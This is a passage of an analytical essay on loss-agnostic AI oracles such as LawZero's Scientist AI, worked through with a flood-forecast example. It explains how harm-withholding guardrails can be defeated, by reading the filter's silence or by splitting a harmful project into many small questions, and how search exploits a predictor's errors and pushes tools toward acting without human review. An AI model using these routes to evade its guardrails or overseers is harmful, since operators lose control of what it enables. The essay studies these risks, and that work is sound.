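Adding every user's loss to the list also does not protect people who never use the oracle. If opening the sluice floods a village downstream, the villagers' losses affect the decision only if the keeper chooses to count them.

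## Forecasts that serve harmful ends as well as good ones

A sluice keeper may fail to consider the villagers downstream, but some people who ask for forecasts profit directly from other people's losses. Suppose a looter lives near the river. For him, the time and risk of setting out are equivalent to losing 3, and he takes goods worth 10 if a flood has emptied the houses, so he gains on average by setting out when the chance of a flood exceeds 0.3.

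In the 200 weeks used earlier, the river floods 40 times, always in the 100 weeks with rain upstream. If the oracle reports 0.2 every week, the looter expects to take 2 on average from a trip that costs him 3, so he stays at home. If it reports 0.4 in rainy weeks and 0 in dry ones, he sets out in the 100 rainy weeks and makes an average of 4 − 3 = 1 each time, or 100 in total. The farmer's loss over the same 200 weeks falls from 200 to 100, so the better forecast is worth as much to the looter as to the farmer.

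The objection is that a guarantee for every loss also covers the losses of people who want to do harm. A developer can't solve this by removing looters from the loss class. A looter who sets out loses 3 whether or not the river floods, and one who stays at home forgoes 10 if it does. A householder loses 3 by carrying the furniture upstairs, or 10 if it stays downstairs and a flood ruins it. Their losses are numerically the same, so any guarantee that covers the householder also covers the looter.

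Training the system on the farmer's loss would not stop the looter either. It would output "move" in the 100 rainy weeks, and a looter who noticed that floods followed 40 of those warnings would set out after every warning. The objection therefore applies to any useful flood warning, though it applies more strongly to a loss-agnostic oracle because its developers promise to serve everyone.

### Better information and third parties

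The statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is better than another for every decision. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) called experiment A more informative than experiment B if, whatever actions are available, a decision-maker with A can achieve any expected losses achievable with B. When there are only two possible states of the world, such as flood and no flood, he proved that this holds exactly when someone who has A could reproduce B by adding randomness. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, Blackwell (1953) removed a restriction to experiments with finitely many outcomes. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the modern statement that every Bayesian decision-maker, with any prior and any loss, does at least as well with the more informative source.

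One half of the theorem is that better forecasts can't make an ideal decision-maker worse off, because someone who receives forecasts of 0.4 and 0 can always act as if both were 0.2. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* describes a simple test for two outcomes: the more informative forecasts are more spread out around the same average. Here, 0.4 half of the time and 0 the other half average 0.2.

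The size of the gain depends on the asker's threshold, t. For someone who loses 10 in an unexpected flood, the better forecasts save 1,000t over the 200 weeks if t is at most 0.2, because the asker no longer pays for protection in the 100 dry weeks. If t is between 0.2 and 0.4, they save 400 − 1,000t, because the asker now pays for protection in the rainy weeks and avoids the losses from 40 floods. The farmer, whose threshold is 0.1, and the looter, whose threshold is 0.3, both gain 100. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* defines the gap between two predictors as the largest gain of this kind across all decision problems with normalised stakes. This measure counts only the payoff of the person who decides.

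Blackwell's definition has the same limit, because it counts only the losses of the person who chooses the action. Suppose the owners of the stolen goods lose the 10 that the looter takes each time. He never comes with the constant forecast, but with the better forecasts he comes in all 40 flood weeks and the owners lose 400, twice the combined gain of the farmer and the looter.

*Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) helps to explain this. It shows that when people do not choose the best action for the loss in question, more informative data can hurt if and only if the expected loss under their decision rule is not concave in the probabilities. (A loss is concave if its value at the average of two forecasts is never below the average of its values at each.) An ideal decision-maker's own expected loss is always concave. For the owners, the decision rule is the looter's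 behaviour and the loss is the stolen goods. Their expected loss is 0 at forecasts of 0 and 0.2, and 4 at a forecast of 0.4. It is not concave, because the loss at 0.2 is below 2, the average of the losses at 0 and 0.4. The better forecasts therefore raise the owners' average loss from 0 to 2 a week.

### What LawZero says about misuse

LawZero does not claim that its non-agentic design, the Scientist AI, solves this problem. The safety argument of July 2026 does not cover deliberate misuse, and LawZero's public statement about that argument, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), repeats the exclusion. Fornasiere and colleagues write that the system "could still be misused" and that access to it will therefore need to be restricted and regulated.

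*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes how somebody could turn the predictor into an agent. The person asks how to achieve some goal, such as building a new weapon, carries out the answer, reports what happened and asks again. The person thus supplies the goal and the means of acting that the designers left out of the predictor.

An oracle that gives only probabilities would barely slow this down. A burglar could ask for the chance of meeting the police on each of three roads, get 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05, and take the third road. The sluice keeper chooses between actions in the same way. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues conclude that preventing misuse will take technical guardrails, security around the system, and law.

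### Restricting who may ask

The oracle's operator could answer only approved people, such as registered farmers and householders. Checking who they are would reduce their privacy, and the operator would turn away some honest people who can't prove their need. It might also approve the looter, who may well own a house by the river and so qualify.

Even perfect checks might not keep the forecast from a looter. The farmer moves the herd in rainy weeks and leaves it in the meadow in dry ones, so a looter who watches the meadow can tell when the forecast is 0.4 and make the same 100 as if he had asked the oracle himself. People usually act on warnings in public, so warnings are hard to keep among approved users. A chemist who learns that a compound is unstable can use the answer without anyone outside the laboratory noticing, so restricting access should work better for such technical questions.

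Access can also come in levels. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues proposed restricted and regulated access to the Scientist AI, together with a public interface that would answer fewer questions. Both levels could use the same trained predictor, because the restrictions can be built into the software around it. The public would still get some answers, but somebody has to decide who gets which level of access. If the emergency services received every forecast and the public received none for rainy weeks, the campsite owner, whose threshold is 0.35, would stay open in those weeks and lose 400 over the 200 weeks instead of 350.

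### Restricting which questions the oracle answers

The public interface would let users ask only for facts and would bar questions about the behaviour of agents. Fornasiere and colleagues give the example of a user who asks what an expert chemist would do, in the user's position, to make LSD. This is a request for instructions, phrased as a question of fact about the chemist.

These limits would stop the burglar, because he asks about police officers, who are agents. The looter could still ask how likely the river is to flood, because that is a factual question about a river. He doesn't need to ask whether the houses will be empty, since he knows that people leave when it floods. Many questions that matter for weapons are also about things rather than agents, such as whether a compound will survive heating.

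Other honest users, besides the council asking about the upstream dam, would also get no answer. A festival organiser could not ask how many people will come, and a doctor could not ask how many patients will finish a course of tablets. For questions about rivers and compounds, preventing harmful use would depend almost entirely on the second copy of the system, which filters out harmful questions.

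### Withholding answers that seem too harmful

The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues define in their July paper is a filter of this kind. Given a harmful event, H, and a threshold, α, it withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that

log-odds of H with the answer − log-odds of H without it ≥ α.

Suppose H is a theft from the village in a given week, and α is 1. In a rainy week, the chance of a theft is 0.01 if the oracle gives no answer and 0.4 if it publishes a forecast of 0.4. The 0.01 allows for other thieves. Publishing would raise the log-odds from about −4.6 to −0.4, so the system withholds the forecast. In a dry week, publishing a forecast of 0 tempts nobody to steal, so the system answers.

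The table shows the expected results over 200 weeks. The householder is the one who can carry the furniture upstairs, and the last column gives the goods the looter takes.

| What the oracle gives | Farmer's loss | Householder's loss | Looter's profit | Stolen goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 every week | 200 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 in rainy weeks, 0 in dry weeks | 100 | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Silence in rainy weeks, 0 in dry weeks; nobody interprets the silence | 100 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
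| Silence in rainy weeks, 0 in dry weeks; everyone interprets the silence | 100 | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Silence in rainy weeks and 34 dry weeks, 0 in the rest; everyone interprets the silence | 134 | 400 | 0 | 0 |

The guardrail works at first, because the looter gets no forecast in rainy weeks and stays at home. The farmer gets no forecast either, but moves the herd out of habit and is no worse off. The householder, however, goes by the long-run rate of 0.2, leaves the furniture downstairs and loses 100 more than with the forecast. In general, withholding the 0.4 forecast hurts honest askers whose thresholds lie between 0.2 and 0.4, a range that includes the looter's threshold.

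The protection ends once somebody keeps records, because the oracle is silent only when the chance of a flood is 0.4, so silence reveals the forecast. The guardrail's formula then gives no reason to withhold the answer, since a theft is just as likely whether or not the oracle answers. The operator could hide the rainy weeks by also keeping the oracle silent in 34 dry ones. The chance of a flood in a silent week would then be 40/134, just under 0.3, and the looter would stay at home. This would have the same effect as a deliberately coarse forecast, and it would raise the farmer's loss to 134.

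Bengio and colleagues warn that their measure assumes withholding is the cautious option, and that the threshold needs a separate analysis where silence is itself risky. Flood warnings are such a case, since someone asleep on the ground floor may drown without one.

A limit on each answer can also miss a harmful project that someone has divided into small questions. Suppose α is 0.5 and each of 20 answers raises the log-odds of an attack by 0.1. Every answer passes, but if the increases add up, the probability of an attack rises from 1 per cent to about 7 per cent. The July paper allows the harm estimate to depend on past questions, which could catch this pattern. The operator would then have to keep a record of what people ask, which would remove more of the privacy that loss-agnostic prediction was meant to offer.

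### The operator's loss

Someone has to choose H and α, and that requires a loss function. In a rainy week, releasing the forecast reduces the loss of each householder of this type by 1 on average, from 4 if the furniture stays downstairs to 3 if it is carried upstairs. It also leads to thefts, with an average total loss to the owners of 4. If the operator counts a stolen television the same as a ruined one and ignores everybody else, it should withhold the forecast when the village has three such householders and release it when there are five. If it considers theft twice as bad as water damage, it should release the forecast only if there are more than eight.

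To set the threshold well, the operator therefore needs to know how many askers there are and what they stand to lose, and must weigh one person's loss against another's. Loss-agnostic prediction was supposed to make this unnecessary. Bengio and colleagues openly call the guarded system "intentionally consequence-sensitive". They say that people must choose which event counts as harmful because the choice is normative, and they leave open how to make that choice well.

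The wording of the rule also matters. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues propose a guardrail that estimates the chance that an output violates at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule. If the rule is "do not help people enter evacuated houses", one interpretation covers only thieves and another also covers rescue crews. A guardrail that follows every interpretation will probably refuse to help the rescuers too, which guards against theft but endangers people trapped upstairs.

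This weakens the claim that the decision stays with the asker. The predictor still uses nobody's loss, so it remains true that a machine can forecast without the asker's valuation. But the asker deals with the whole system, including the guardrail. A householder who receives a forecast of 0.4 can decide freely what to do about it. If the system withholds the forecast because the operator is worried about theft, the householder is still formally free to choose but loses some effective choice. They leave the furniture downstairs and may never find out why they got no answer.

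With a guardrail, the operator decides which forecasts people receive, but people still decide what to do with them. This is better for the asker than a system that recommends actions, because that system builds somebody's loss function into every answer. If the guardrail withholds one answer in a thousand, the other 999 still favour no asker over another. The operator's claim to be neutral weakens as the guardrail withholds more.

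### Floods and weapons

A defender of open access can reply that honest askers greatly outnumber malicious ones and can use the same forecasts to protect themselves. For floods, this is a good argument. In a village with 100 of these householders, the better forecasts save them 10,000 over the 200 weeks, while one looter takes 400, so it would take 25 such looters to cancel the benefit. The villagers can also see when the looter is likely to come. If a guard costs 1 per rainy week and keeps him away, they pay 100 to avoid losing 400, and the same guard keeps other looters away too.

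Screening would make this village worse off. Suppose the operator's checks stop 90 per cent of looters but wrongly refuse 5 per cent of householders. On average, the checks prevent 360 in thefts, but the five householders they refuse lose 500.

The argument depends on three facts about floods: a looter can take only so much, the defence is quick and cheap, and honest users need the same forecast as the looter. Weapons may differ in all three respects. Suppose a million honest askers each gain 100 from an oracle, or 100 million in total. If one malicious asker can use it to raise the chance of an attack by one percentage point, and the attack would do 100 billion of damage, the expected harm is 1 billion, and it would take ten million honest askers to offset it.

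Defenders may not be able to prepare in time, even with the same forecast as the attacker. If only one of 50 possible designs for a weapon works, a forecast that identifies it spares the attacker about 25 failed attempts on average. Defenders learn what to prepare for, but a vaccine or a new detector may take years to develop. They can sometimes act faster, for example by controlling a key ingredient, so the attacker won't always have the advantage.

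An operator can refuse one kind of question and answer the rest, so the harm from answering each kind should be compared with the benefit of answering that kind, not with the oracle's total benefit. Very few honest people need to know which weapon design is the most lethal, so refusing to say does little harm. Refusing flood forecasts would prevent some burglary but do a great deal of harm. The hard cases lie between these, such as the toxicity of a new compound, which drug developers and poison centres have good reasons to ask about. For these questions, giving vetted laboratories more access than the public seems better than refusing everyone, even though some vetting decisions will be wrong.

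Bengio, Cohen and colleagues expect regulations and treaties to reduce but not eliminate the risk that hostile actors will turn a non-agentic system into a dangerous agent. They suggest that defending against such an agent may eventually require a safe superintelligent agent, the kind of system the Scientist AI was meant to let people postpone building.

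## The work left to the person who asks

An honest asker with a reliable forecast must still know which actions are open to them, put a loss on each result, combine the forecast with anything they know that the oracle doesn't, and work out the best response. The objection is that many people will do this badly and would be better served by a system that told them what to do.

### Actions, losses and arithmetic

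An oracle that answers only "How likely is a flood?" doesn't tell the asker about actions they have overlooked. At a forecast of 0.3, a festival organiser compares a loss of 6 for cancelling with an expected loss of 3 for going ahead. Moving the festival to higher ground might mean a loss of only 2, but a better forecast won't help an organiser who hasn't thought of moving it.

The person who asks often needs only a rough number for a loss. In the 100 weeks of the first example, the chance of a flood is 0.05, 0.3 or 0.7. The farmer counts the loss of the herd as 10, but any figure from about 3.4 to 19 would lead to the same decisions. The exact figure matters only when a forecast is close to the asker's threshold.

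Applying the wrong threshold can leave a person worse off than ignoring the oracle. A farmer who uses the engineer's cutoff of 0.5 would move the animals only when a flood is more likely than not, and would do worse than by moving the herd every week regardless of the forecast.

### Salting roads in the laboratory

In experiments on weather forecasts, people have generally done better than that farmer. In *A Laboratory Study of the Benefits of Including Uncertainty Information in Weather Forecasts*, Roulston, Bolton and colleagues (2006) had students use a temperature forecast to decide whether to pay for salting roads. Students who also saw the forecast's standard error, which measures how far it typically misses, made better decisions than those who saw only the temperature.

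Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) ran three experiments with a similar task in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*. Participants managed a road maintenance company and chose between paying for salt and risking a penalty for icy roads. Some saw only the predicted overnight low. Others also saw how uncertain it was, or received advice that worked like an official warning. People who saw the uncertainty were more likely than those with the plain forecast to salt when it was worthwhile and to hold back when it wasn't. They also trusted the forecast more. When the forecasts became less accurate, people with the plain forecast grew reluctant to act, and stating the uncertainty reduced this reluctance.

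This is good evidence that the public can use probabilities, contrary to a common worry. But the experimenters had done most of the asker's work by naming the two actions, stating the costs in money, and giving participants no private information to combine with the forecast.

### Counting the same rain twice

Combining a forecast with one's own evidence is harder. Suppose the oracle reports a 0.4 probability of a flood, and the organiser then sees heavy rain upstream. In the 200-week example, it rained before all 40 floods but in only 60 of the 160 weeks without one. Taken alone, rain therefore multiplies the odds of a flood by 1/0.375, or 8/3. A forecast of 0.4 means odds of 2 to 3. If the organiser multiplies these by 8/3, the odds become 16 to 9, a probability of 0.64. This is above the organiser's threshold of 0.6, so the organiser would cancel the festival.

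The mistake is that the oracle reported 0.4 *because* it was raining. The correct rule is

new odds = odds from the forecast × P(evidence | flood, forecast) / P(evidence | no flood, forecast).

Every week with a forecast of 0.4 has rain upstream, so the probability of rain is 1 whether or not the river then floods. Knowing about the rain should therefore leave the forecast at 0.4. Knowing that engineers have closed the dam for repairs should raise it to 1, because this oracle doesn't use that fact and a flood is certain in the 10 weeks when the dam is closed. The table gives the organiser's expected loss over the 200 weeks.

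| How the organiser uses the forecast | Loss |
|---|---|
| Takes 0.4 at face value and always goes ahead | 400 |
| Counts the rain again and cancels in every rainy week | 600 |
| Ignores the rain but cancels during dam repairs | 360 |

Private knowledge can help, but only if the organiser can tell which of their evidence the oracle has already used. The simplest solution is to put the evidence in the question and let the oracle combine it with the rest: "It is raining upstream and the dam is under repair. How likely is a flood?" The organiser gives up some privacy this way, and it works only for evidence that a person can put into words and the oracle can interpret.

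Trained professionals also double count. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 180 radiologists assess chest X-rays from 324 patients' cases. They varied whether the radiologists saw an AI system's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses, but the AI's probabilities helped only when the AI was confident and did harm when it was uncertain.

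The study traced this to two errors. Radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own, and they ignored the overlap between the two, although both came largely from the same image. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless somebody can correct these errors, it is usually best to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist with AI help. This result is awkward for loss-agnostic prediction, which relies on a person to use the AI's forecast in making the decision.

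Software can do some of the work of combining a forecast with an expert's judgement. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah start with a multicalibrated predictor, which sorts cases into groups within which no rule in a chosen class can predict much more about the outcome. They then check whether an expert's past judgements still covary with the outcomes within each group. The software uses the expert's judgement to refine the forecast only in groups where they do.

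They prove that the refined forecast's squared error in that cell is lower than that of any rule in the class by at least 4c² − 2α. Here c is the covariance between the expert's judgement and the outcome, and α is the tolerance of the multicalibration. In the cell of rainy weeks, "it is raining" has no covariance with flooding, so the software would ignore an organiser who kept reporting rain. A report of dam repairs has a covariance of 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, which guarantees an improvement of at least 0.0144 if α is 0. The squared error actually falls from 0.24 to 0.20.

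In Alur and colleagues' study of collapsed lungs, physicians did not beat the algorithms on average. But their judgement improved the prediction for nearly 30 per cent of patients, whom the software could identify in advance. The researchers point out that doctors can examine the patient, while the algorithm has only the image. The doctors therefore had useful knowledge, and the difficulty lies in how people weigh it. However, the method needs a record of each expert's judgements and the outcomes, which few farmers or festival organisers keep.

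### Answers from language models

A language model's prose, as well as its numbers, influences the people who question it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2025) compared models' confidence in their answers with users' confidence in those answers after reading them. Users overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the standard explanations. Longer explanations made users more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Users judged accuracy better when the researchers changed the wording to match the model's confidence.

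In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues gave 991 people six forecasting questions and an assistant they could consult. They designed one assistant to follow the methods of expert forecasters and another to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group had a less advanced assistant that gave no numerical forecasts. The groups with the other two assistants were both between 24 and 28 per cent more accurate than the control group. Encouragingly, people gained from the help, but the deliberately poor adviser helped about as much as the good one. Without one unusual question, the gain was 41 per cent with the better assistant and 29 per cent with the other. Because the control group also had a weaker model, the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the probabilities.

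An AI that makes recommendations still leaves work to the user. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, gave 1,298 members of the public medical scenarios and asked them to identify possible conditions and choose what to do, such as calling an ambulance or staying at home. Working alone, the language models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5 per cent, no better than a control group that used whatever sources they liked. The models are now old, but part of the failure came from users, who left out information or didn't take up a correct suggestion. A better model may ask better questions, but its usefulness still depends on what people tell it and what they do with the reply.

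One remedy is to train the model on how well its readers forecast after reading its answer. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) call a model linguistically calibrated if its text enables readers to make calibrated forecasts. They first taught a version of Llama 2, a small open model, to include phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance" in long answers. Then they used reinforcement learning. A simulated reader used the model's text to forecast the answers to related questions, and the model's reward depended on a proper score of those forecasts. The resulting text led to better-calibrated forecasts than text from models trained for factual accuracy, and the improvement carried over to scientific and biomedical questions.

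Later work has put the probability into the model's own score. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trains a reasoning model to give an answer together with a confidence q. The reward is

c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The second term is the Brier score, which rewards honest reporting. The training improved calibration without a loss of accuracy. But it checks the number the model states, not the number a reader takes away.

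The earlier method is closer to what the person asking needs, but it is a poor fit for the Scientist AI because it rewards text for its effect on a reader, which consequence invariance forbids. That effect is harmless as long as the reader is simulated and the questions concern settled facts. If a company used its customers as the readers and rewarded the model for their satisfaction instead of their forecasts, the same procedure would teach the model to persuade.

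### Thresholds and decision curves

Medical guidelines often set a risk threshold for treatment so that patients don't have to work one out themselves. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, for example, recommends offering a statin to people whose ten-year risk of heart disease or stroke is 10 per cent or more. To apply this rule, a doctor needs only the patient's risk score. But the threshold reflects an average view of how bad a heart attack is compared with taking a daily pill, so a patient who strongly dislikes pills may reasonably wait until the risk is 20 per cent. A published threshold is a useful default for people with no firm view, provided they are also told the probability.

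Decision curves help people with different thresholds choose between forecasters. Vickers and Elkin (2006) introduced them in *Decision Curve Analysis*. For a threshold t, they define the net benefit of a forecast as

(true alarms / n) − (false alarms / n) × t/(1 − t),

where n is the number of cases. The factor t/(1 − t) sets the price of a false alarm. For the farmer, t is 0.1 and the factor is 1/9, so nine false alarms cancel the benefit of one true one. Here are the net benefits over the 200 weeks:

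| Threshold | Always act | 0.2 every week | 0.4 in rainy weeks, 0 in dry weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer, 0.1 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.167 |
| Campsite owner, 0.35 | −0.231 | 0 | 0.038 |
| Organiser, 0.6 | −1.0 | 0 | 0 |

Never acting always has a net benefit of 0. A decision curve plots net benefit at every threshold, so each asker can look up the value at their own. The farmer learns that the constant forecast of 0.2 is no more useful than always making the same choice, and the organiser learns that neither forecast is worth paying for. An omniprediction guarantee gives the same kind of assurance in advance, but few askers could understand one, whereas a hospital or a farmers' union could publish a decision curve.

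The curve assumes that people use the forecast correctly. It gives the organiser a net benefit of 0 for going ahead when the forecast is 0.4. An organiser who counts the rain twice cancels in all 100 rainy weeks, which gives 40 true alarms, 60 false alarms and a net benefit of −0.25. To detect this mistake, somebody would have to record how people used the forecasts as well as what the river did.

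### Software that works out the action

The best remedy for most of the mistakes described so far is a program that does the arithmetic for the asker. The farmer would still judge what moving the animals costs and what losing them would cost, and would enter both figures. The program would then get the probability from the oracle and display "move" or "leave". A good program would also suggest actions the farmer had missed and warn when a forecast was close to the threshold.

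Joining the farmer's predictor to a loss and a best response also makes the combined system a decision rule. It takes little more to turn a decision rule into an agent. The sluice keeper's program gets both flood forecasts from the oracle, adds the keeper's losses, compares 3 for shut with 2 for open, and displays "open". If an engineer connects the output to the sluice's motor and runs the program every hour, it opens and shuts the sluice by itself, with the same predictor as before.

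Developers build present-day AI agents in a similar way. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) describes them as a fixed language model joined to a general computing device by software called a harness. The model writes a program, the device runs it, and the harness adds the result to the model's next input. The paper calls the original request plus all the results so far the context, γ, and defines a policy, π, as the strategy that picks the next action from the context. A loss-agnostic predictor Q and a loss ℓ are enough to define one:

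π(γ) = the action a with the lowest value of Σ Q(y | γ, a) × ℓ(a, y),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes y. Fornasiere and colleagues set out to limit a system's goals and its means of acting. In this formula the loss supplies the goal, and the motor supplies the means.

In the automatic version, the asker chooses a loss once and may never look at another decision. Suppose opening the sluice has a 0.05 chance of flooding the village downstream, and the keeper forgot to enter the loss of 100 that a flood would cause. Including it raises the expected loss from opening from 2 to 7, so the sluice should stay shut. A keeper who reads "open" on a screen may remember the village before turning the wheel, but a motorized sluice could open before anyone notices the omission.

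### Karnofsky's case for tools

Many people in AI safety have argued about whether the step from displaying an action to carrying it out can be left to humans. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an influential case that it can in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He was criticising the institute, which wanted to work out how to give a very powerful AI safe goals. He thought that even a design checked by 100 experts would probably end in disaster if people switched it on as an agent, and that the institute was neglecting a safer option.

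Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. It scores possible routes, displays the best one, and lets the driver change the settings or ignore the advice. It has no goal that tricking the driver would serve. In his account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating the action that would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool explains it to the user, along with its likely effects and the alternatives. If programmers can write the calculation as a separate step, they can leave out the instruction to act. Karnofsky expected tools to be the normal form of advanced AI, because almost all software already worked that way.

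A loss-agnostic oracle goes further, since it doesn't contain P either. But the sluice program shows that adding P takes a few lines of code, so Karnofsky's argument and the replies to it apply to both.

Karnofsky answered three objections. The first was that an AI capable of improving itself would have to be an agent. He replied that a tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and become a better tool. The second was that an AI would need to act to gather data. He replied that it could recommend what data to collect, and that people could stop reviewing some steps once experience had shown those steps to be safe. The third was that competitors would build agents in a race for power. He replied that anyone so reckless would also ignore research on safe goals, so the answer was security to stop them.

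The reply about data is a larger concession than it seems. If people stop reviewing steps that have gone well, a tool that performs well will gradually become an agent, and every stage will look reasonable to those involved. The reply about the race is a fair criticism of the organisation he was addressing, but it doesn't show that people will keep using tools.

According to the summary in *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of that organisation, replied that tool AI was not simple to build, and not obviously how anyone should or would develop advanced AI. Much of the difficulty is in explaining a plan to the user. A plan for a new drug may have thousands of effects, and something has to select the few that the user sees. An oracle that gives probabilities for outcomes the asker has named avoids part of this problem, but it can't warn about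 an outcome that nobody asked about.

*Tools want to become agents* argues that when someone asks a tool AI for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available, the best plan may be to let the AI act, since the AI is one of those resources. A disinterested oracle could produce the same result by answering honestly. Suppose a council asks for the chance of a flood this winter, and the oracle's forecast is 0.1 if a human keeper operates the sluice and 0.02 if software does. The council then has a good reason to hand control to the software.

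By 2016 Karnofsky was more worried about AI. He listed the risks from advanced AI first in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016). He had once thought that the difference between tools and agents might explain why experts seemed unconcerned, but he no longer believed they had a good reason of that kind.

### Why tools might not stay tools

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that there are economic reasons to remove the person from the decision. Speeding up one part of a process helps less as the slower parts take up more of the total time. If a human overseer accounts for half the time a trading firm spends on each decision, even infinitely fast software can only double the firm's speed unless the firm removes the overseer. People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where humans and programs play as teams, human judgement once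 won games, but Gwern writes that by about 2007 teams increasingly won because the human on the other side had made a mistake. Customers also want results rather than advice, just as a driver would rather arrive than receive good directions.

This argument is strong for fast, frequent decisions and much weaker for others. The farmer needs perhaps ten minutes a week to read the forecast and decide, so removing the farmer from that decision would save about 0.1 per cent of the week. Evacuating a town or approving a drug is more like the farmer's problem than the trader's, and a mistake does far more harm than the delay. Gwern accepts that law and the fear of rare disasters may slow the spread of agents, but expects the pressure to continue.

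He also argues that agency makes a system more intelligent, because an agent can choose which data to learn from, which experiment to run next and how long to think about a problem. For example, a medical trial that can stop as soon as the answer is clear may need only a fraction of the patients that a trial of fixed size needs. He adds a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose to only answer questions.

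The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act, and it compares performance, not safety. A sluice program with a motor can do everything the display can, but it can also flood the village. Choosing which data to study is also a much narrower freedom than sending emails or moving money. A developer could let a system pick its next training example without connecting it to the sluice.

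Gwern's view of what people would build has held up well so far. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, laboratories are trying to make their systems agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. Karnofsky's separation between calculating and acting still partly holds, since the harness that lets a language model act is separate software, and a developer can run the model without it. But most developers also train the model itself by rewarding successful actions, so removing the harness doesn't leave the disinterested calculator he described.

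### Agents on an honest predictor

Yoshua Bengio accepts that the world wants agents and plans to build them from a core without goals. In the July paper, Bengio and colleagues put any agency the system needs into the scaffold. Earlier in 2026, he told 80,000 Hours that LawZero would first offer its predictor as a guardrail for other companies' agents, then build an agentic Scientist AI. This AI would use the predictor to estimate how likely each action was to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and choose on that basis.

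The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that critics had once objected to the plan because an oracle that is so easy to turn into an agent may not stay safe. Bengio replied that the agent could keep the predictor's safety, provided nobody trained the agent to exploit the predictor's mistakes.

Searching through many actions tends to find the ones that the predictor has misjudged. Suppose there are 1,000 possible plans for keeping a town dry, and each has a 0.3 chance of causing serious harm downstream. The predictor gets 990 of them right but gives the other 10 a risk of 0.01. A council that considers two plans has about a 2 per cent chance of encountering a misjudged one. A program that searches all 1,000 for a plan with a risk below 0.05 will always choose one of the 10. The predictor's average error is the same in both cases, so a good record with human askers is little evidence of how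 it will perform inside an agent.

Bengio offers two protections. In the first, the predictor would estimate how far to trust each of its answers, and the system would reject any action whose risk it couldn't estimate reliably. If this caught 99 per cent of the misjudged plans, an average of 0.1 would get through from a search of 1,000 plans, and about 10 from a search of 100,000. The second protection is meant to stop a wider search from bringing the problem back. The same neural network would choose actions and estimate their harm, and its developers would train it to avoid areas where the harm estimates are uncertain. Bengio concedes that no guardrail could withstand an adversary who trained a separate agent to defeat it.

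Bengio says that similar mathematics can give the agent the same kind of guarantee as the predictor. If an untrained network could achieve a harmful goal only by extraordinary luck, the trained agent would also have a vanishingly small chance of achieving it. The July paper doesn't establish this, because it excludes such agents. The guarantee would also require training from scratch, which would cost about as much as training the leading models. At the time of the interview, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists. Bengio expected to start with small models and with further training of existing ones, which would not have the guarantee.

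Critics doubt that the agent would be as safe as the predictor at its core. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* predicts that the training method will fall short, and that a successful version would have the same alignment failures as other agents. *AI Safety* (2026) takes the milder view that the predictor would be one useful component among several. If an agent proposed installing a software patch, the predictor could forecast the consequences, but the operator would still need independent checks and controls over the rest of the system.

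Wiblin made the case for patching today's agents instead. If patches could cut the risk of disaster from 50 per cent to 10, they would remove four times as much risk as a perfect method that eliminated the last 10. Bengio answered that people should do both, since nobody knows whether the patches will work.

Such an agent would still need the asker to say what they want, and a goal can express this less well than a loss. Suppose the farmer tells the agent to keep the herd dry, and it picks the action most likely to succeed. Moving the animals always succeeds, while leaving them succeeds with probability 0.95 even in the safest weeks. The agent therefore moves them every week, which costs the farmer 100 over 100 weeks, whereas acting on the forecasts would have cost 70. The farmer can correct this by telling the agent that a move costs 1 and a drowned herd costs 10, but these are the same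 two numbers the farmer would need to act on the forecasts.
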